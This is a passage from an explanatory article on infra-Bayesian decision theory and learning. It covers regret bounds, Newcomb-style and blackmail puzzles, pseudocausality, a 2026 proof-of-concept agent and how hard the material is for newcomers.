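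H × √(S³ × A × E)

The two bounds use different reward scales, which accounts for one of the two factors of H in the older bound. Ignoring that difference, constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when E exceeds S⁷ × A. For ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes. The improvement matters for the theory because it gives the best possible dependence on E, but it might never show up in a small experiment.

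Their general method of prediction works like a betting market. Each law has a bettor, and the algorithm sets its forecasts so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor whose law is true profits on average when the forecasts stray outside that law's credal set. No bettor can own more than the total, so the forecasts can't stray far for long. The market also needs a pessimist, who profits when the forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose a true law caps a lever's expected loss at 0.3, the actual expected loss is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.1. The forecast fits the law but understates the loss. The algorithm then uses the forecasts to choose actions that either keep regret low or help to rule out laws.

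Appel and Kosoy did not make the supra-MDP algorithm efficient, and Gelb lists as an open problem whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves a √E bound. Work published in late 2026 has not settled it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time learner with regret of order √T after T rounds, but only for a lever problem in which the levers and the outcomes both form round balls and each law is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a weaker T^(2/3) bound, which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T from their notes.

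Small changes to this problem make it NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, so the hard case is not unusual. Finding the minimax lever is then hard even when the law is known, although Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard. They leave efficient learners for Appel and Kosoy's setting to future work.

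A month later Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, proved a square-root bound for a related game in which both players move at once. The order of moves matters in a game where the agent picks heads or tails and loses if the opponent picks the same. An agent that randomises loses half the time against an opponent who moves simultaneously, and every time against one who sees its choice first. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the easier standard, in which the opponent sees the agent's choice, so their bound does not carry over to the simultaneous game. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for every table of possible future losses, and with ten states, ten steps and a thousand episodes there can be about 10⁴⁰ tables. They call a polynomial-time version an important open question.

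### How much detail a law needs

David Matolcsi, whose non-technical explanation of the theory won the prize money, doubts that workable laws can be much less detailed than full hypotheses. The law that contains every environment is always true, and every policy has zero regret under it. But if losses run from 0 to 1, its V(Λ) is 1, and the inequality guarantees only that the agent's loss will be at most 1, which is true of any policy. A proof that a class of laws is learnable therefore does not resolve Matolcsi's doubt, because somebody also has to find a true law that is simple and has a low V(Λ).

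The tiger example provides a partial answer. At c = 0.10, the guaranteed loss of 0.16 comes entirely from what the group knows about managing. The guarantee would be the same if the range for doing nothing were as wide as 0 to 1. A law therefore needs detail about only one good policy. Appel and Kosoy rely on this in their proof for supra-MDPs. They replace each law with a substitute that has one recommended action for each state and time step, a single inequality about what follows that action, and no constraint on the other actions. The substitute is true whenever the original is, and low regret under the substitute implies low regret under the original.

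This means the agent doesn't have to describe actions it won't take, but each inequality still involves a number for every possible next state. In the physical world the agent would have to merge enormous numbers of states, and merging unlike states widens the credal sets. If the range for managing the tigers also widened to 0 to 1, no guarantee would remain.

Kosoy told a reader that her hypothesis class probably includes some law that is true and still informative, though less detailed than the world. Appel and Kosoy suggest a household robot that uses ordinary probabilities for its own movements and for objects, and sets of probabilities for the people around it. This division is sensible, but they give no figures for it. If the sets allow people to get in the robot's way constantly, the lowest loss it can guarantee may be only slightly lower than if it stood still.

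## Late 2025 and 2026: agents that are predicted, a first implementation and the readers' response

The fifth and last part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Gelb published on 3 December 2025, deals with opponents who respond to what they expect an agent to do, whereas the regret bounds in the fourth part deal with opponents who respond to what it does. Omega, who picked its questions by predicting Bob's answers, is an opponent of the first kind. Such opponents matter for alignment because, as Gelb had noted in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an AI needs a decision theory that leads to good choices even in situations very different from its training.

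### Probability that vanishes

A classical environment cannot respond to a prediction, so Gelb makes the predicted policy part of the state of the world. At the start of each episode, the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, so Nature may choose any policy as the predicted one. As long as the agent acts as predicted, events unfold as they would given that prediction. Gelb assigns zero probability to what follows any other action, because a perfect predictor is never wrong.

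She doesn't scale the remaining probabilities back up to 1. A contribution, in her terms, gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers may add up to less than 1. Gelb interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the one with zeros everywhere and is downward closed, meaning that it also contains everything smaller than any of its members. The smaller members never change the worst case, because losses are never negative. The expected loss is the maximum, over all contributions θ in the set, of

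sum over outcomes x of θ(x) × L(x)

Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, as if it had led to an outcome with no loss. Nature maximises the loss, so a wrong prediction usually leaves it worse off.

In Newcomb's problem, box A holds $1,000, and Omega has put $1 million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only B. Otherwise B is empty. Let the loss be 0 for $1 million and 1 for $1,000. If the agent takes only B, its loss is 0 whether or not Nature predicts correctly, because the probability vanishes when the prediction fails. If it takes both boxes, a correct prediction gives a loss of 1. Under the minimax rule, the agent therefore takes only B. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action brings about. Since the money is already in the box or it isn't, this agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

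Appel and Kosoy had achieved the same effect in 2020 with their "Nirvana trick", in which an agent that defies its prediction goes to a state of very high or infinite reward. One of them later wrote that the trick had started as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now followed naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. The trick depends on the agent assuming the worst. Someone replying to a puzzled reader pointed out that an agent that assumed the best would need the opposite rule, with hell as the penalty for a wrong prediction.

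### The honest blackmailer

Newcomb's problem only needs probabilities to vanish all at once, but in XOR blackmail part of the probability vanishes and part remains. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. The blackmailer writes a letter saying that either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if it is true.

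An agent that pays gets the letter whenever the house is sound. An agent that refuses gets it only when there are termites. With a loss of 1 for $1 million and 0.001 for $1,000, the expected losses are

paying: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

refusing: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Refusing is better by an average of $990 a round, since it has no effect on the termites and saves the payments. But Gelb's agent doesn't start from these two sums. It has to consider what happens under every prediction Nature could make:

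| | Nature predicts paying | Nature predicts refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.01099 | 0 |
| Agent refuses | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the agent pays when Nature has predicted refusal, there are two cases. With probability 0.99 there are no termites, no letter arrives and the loss is 0. With probability 0.01 the letter arrives and the agent contradicts the prediction by paying, so that 0.01 of probability is removed and the termite damage is not counted. The largest loss is 0.01099 in the top row, where the agent pays, and 0.01 in the bottom row, where it refuses, so the agent refuses.

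Evidential decision theory recommends paying here because it tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news, and paying after getting the letter is evidence against termites. A reader of an earlier explainer had suspected that the Nirvana trick was merely this theory in disguise. According to the reply, the two agree in Newcomb's problem but differ in counterfactual mugging.

In that problem, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Paying gains nothing after the coin lands heads, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for gaining $10,000, 1 for losing $100 and about 0.990 for breaking even. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5 if Nature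 predicts correctly and about 0.495 if it doesn't. An agent that refuses has a worst-case expected loss of 0.990, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

### The box that is never full

The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing B full, would take B alone. An agent that would do this always finds B full and leaves with $1 million. Gelb's losses are 0 for $1 million, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing, so the best possible loss is 0.

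Nature, however, can predict that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B full. B is then empty, and the agent's best option is to take both boxes for $1,000. Because it never sees a full box, it can't prove the prediction wrong, so no probability vanishes and the loss stays at 0.999. The agent can't guarantee a lower loss, whatever it plans to do with a full box. The minimax rule therefore can't distinguish a plan that really earns $1 million from one that earns $1,000.

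The method works if Omega's choice depends on how the agent would respond to an empty box. Suppose Omega leaves B empty only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it empty, would take both boxes. If the agent would in fact take only the empty box, leaving B empty would make Omega's prediction false. Nature therefore has to show the agent a full box, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

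Gelb's condition of pseudocausality separates these cases. It requires an optimal policy π* such that any policy that agrees with π* in every history it can lead to is also optimal. A suboptimal policy therefore cannot differ from π* only in situations it never reaches. The full-box problem violates this condition, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing B full never sees it full.

By the theorem, if pseudocausality holds, the lowest worst-case loss in Gelb's model approaches the true optimum as the agent repeats the problem and becomes more far-sighted. Policies that are optimal for the model in that limit are also optimal for the real problem.

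Nature can always predict correctly, so the worst-case loss is never below the true loss. To bound the worst-case loss from above, suppose the agent follows π* in every episode. Pseudocausality means that Nature can push an episode's loss above the optimum only with a prediction that π* has some chance of contradicting. Each such episode leaves at most a fraction α < 1 of the remaining probability, so at most αᵐ is left after m of them. If α is 0.9, about half a percent is left after fifty. The average loss cannot exceed the surviving probability, so Nature gains nothing by continuing. Fifty bad episodes also add little to the average loss when the agent looks many thousands of episodes ahead.

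The same reasoning shows why an imperfect predictor can be easier to deal with. Suppose that Omega also fills the box, with a small probability ε, when it expects the agent to take both. The agent then sometimes sees a full box, and by taking B alone it contradicts Nature's prediction. With ε at 1%, both plans have a worst-case loss of about 0.989 over a single episode. If the agent takes B alone, its worst-case average loss falls to about 0.37 over a hundred episodes and about 0.04 over a thousand, but if it takes both, the loss stays at 0.989.

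If Omega erred once in a million times, reaching 0.04 would take about ten million episodes. The repair therefore does little for an AI that meets a very good predictor only a few times. The theorem also compares optimal policies and gives no rate of learning, and an agent can benefit from it only if its hypotheses include a suitable model of the predictor.

Gelb regards infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the procedure that a predictor simulates. Functional decision theory gives the best answer in all her examples, including the full-box one. In her view, the infra-Bayesian version has the advantage of being definite enough to run as code in an agent that learns.

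### An agent in code

In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the first proof-of-concept implementation. Its fourteen co-first authors worked with a mentor, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago, through SPAR, a part-time programme that doesn't require previous research experience. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper. The paper cites Gelb's first part for the argument that Bayesian agents go wrong when the truth is not among their hypotheses. It also gives more ordinary examples of predicted agents than Omega, namely self-driving cars whose style other drivers anticipate and recommendation systems whose users adapt to them.

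The agent's belief is a finite set of pairs, each with a weighted probability distribution and a number called the offset. Without the offset, an agent that assumes the worst can change its mind for no good reason. Appel and Kosoy had illustrated this with a fair coin that the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the agent loses 1 if its answer doesn't match the coin. In the other, it loses 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it loses 1 for saying "heads" and nothing for saying "tails".

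Before the toss, the best plan is to always say "tails", which has a worst-case loss of 0.5. Matching the coin has a worst-case loss of 0.75. But once the coin has landed heads, either answer could lose 1, so a naive agent has no reason to prefer one. The offset is the loss the plan would have had on tails, weighted by the probability of tails, which comes to 0 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts back makes "tails" the better answer again.

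Aryal and colleagues first checked that their agent, when its set has a single member, matches a Bayesian one. The two agents got identical results on four problems with two levers.

They then tried Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and up to $10 in the other. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%, which is optimal. However, the team had given the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The agent also calculated the predictor's response to each policy directly. The experiment therefore does not test Gelb's vanishing probabilities or her theorem, and any agent that compared whole policies by their expected payoff would have done as well.

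In another test, lever 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents did worse in their worst case, but the team had made them certain of one extreme pair of probabilities within the allowed ranges. The team acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen lever 2.

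The most informative experiment involves a trap. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents have priors of 99% or 1%.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
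|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These Bayesian agents always choose the lever that looks best. The team also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This barely helped with the wrong prior, where the median regret was 595.2.

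The infra-Bayesian agent beats the Bayesian one only when the Bayesian is badly wrong about the risk. The figures imply that each pull of the better lever loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian that had identified the better lever would therefore avoid it if the agent gave the risky world a probability above 4%, as it would with an ordinary cautious prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's, because it kept to the worse lever.

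The paper notes that its agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. It measures regret against the best policy for the true world, which is a harder standard than Gelb's. An agent that keeps to the worse lever has little regret when judged against a law that allows both safe and risky worlds, since no agent could guarantee more without knowing which kind of world it was in. The regret grows because the agent leaves the question of risk permanently open, and this growth doesn't contradict the bounds in Gelb's fourth part.

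The implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, no changing state and small sets of hypotheses. It could not represent Gelb's tigers, whose population in one year affects their population in the next. The team says work on problems with several steps has begun, but leaves open how to scale the method to large hypothesis classes or to the function approximators, such as neural networks, that practical systems use.

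### Who can read it now

In a note now at the top of the 2020 sequence's page, Appel and Kosoy say they no longer recommend it as an introduction, call its notation obsolete and refer newcomers to Gelb's work. They add that the sequence still contains some results that appear nowhere else.

One of these gaps affected the implementation. As a reader of the fifth part remarked, Gelb doesn't discuss how an infra-Bayesian agent updates its beliefs. Aryal and colleagues needed a rule for this and took it, along with the offsets, from the 2020 posts. Gelb's sequence stated the problem clearly, but they still had to work from material that many earlier readers couldn't follow.

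The few comments are encouraging. One person called the first part the "Best explanation of this I've seen." The readers who questioned the formula for total loss and the averaging in infra-regret had followed the definitions closely enough to test them, and they got answers.

The reader who noticed the missing update rule also asked whether contributions were the same as the weighted probability measures that Halpern and Leung had studied. The reply was that Halpern and Leung minimise the worst-case weighted regret, whereas infra-Bayesian agents minimise the worst-case loss. Minimising regret in their sense works badly for a learner, because reducing the corresponding regret in Markov decision processes can take an impractical amount of data. The exchange was useful, but its participants were already specialists. On the forum's index page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, the first part has 57 points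 from readers' votes, and the fifth has 16 points and two comments. These totals don't measure how many people read each part, and nobody has published figures on how many finished the sequence or gave up.

In October 2025 Kosoy also posted recordings of lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers, and recommended Gelb's sequence, then unfinished, as a complement. The *Announcement* of a six-week online course in January 2025 indicates the usual entry level. It asked for the mathematical proficiency of a university mathematics major, for a course that would cover only the beginning of the path to infra-Bayesianism.

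The 2026 paper is better evidence of a lower barrier, because fourteen people from a programme open to beginners produced working code. But they had a mentor, and it is unclear from the paper how much any of them learned from Gelb or whether they could have written the code without her.

Lack of money is another barrier. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship* (2025), Kosoy proposed a programme to train researchers, then cancelled it for that year because she had no funding. For a fellowship in 2026, she described the typical applicant as a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, and required experience proving original theorems.

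By the third part of Gelb's sequence, readers need to be comfortable with convex sets, continuity, compactness and several topologies. The fifth part is easier in one respect, because a contribution on a finite set is a list of numbers, but infinite histories still require measure theory. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* also includes functional analysis, computational complexity and category theory. The sequence leaves out infra-Bayesian physicalism, so readers who want to check the mathematics behind Kosoy's plan for learning human values still need the older posts.
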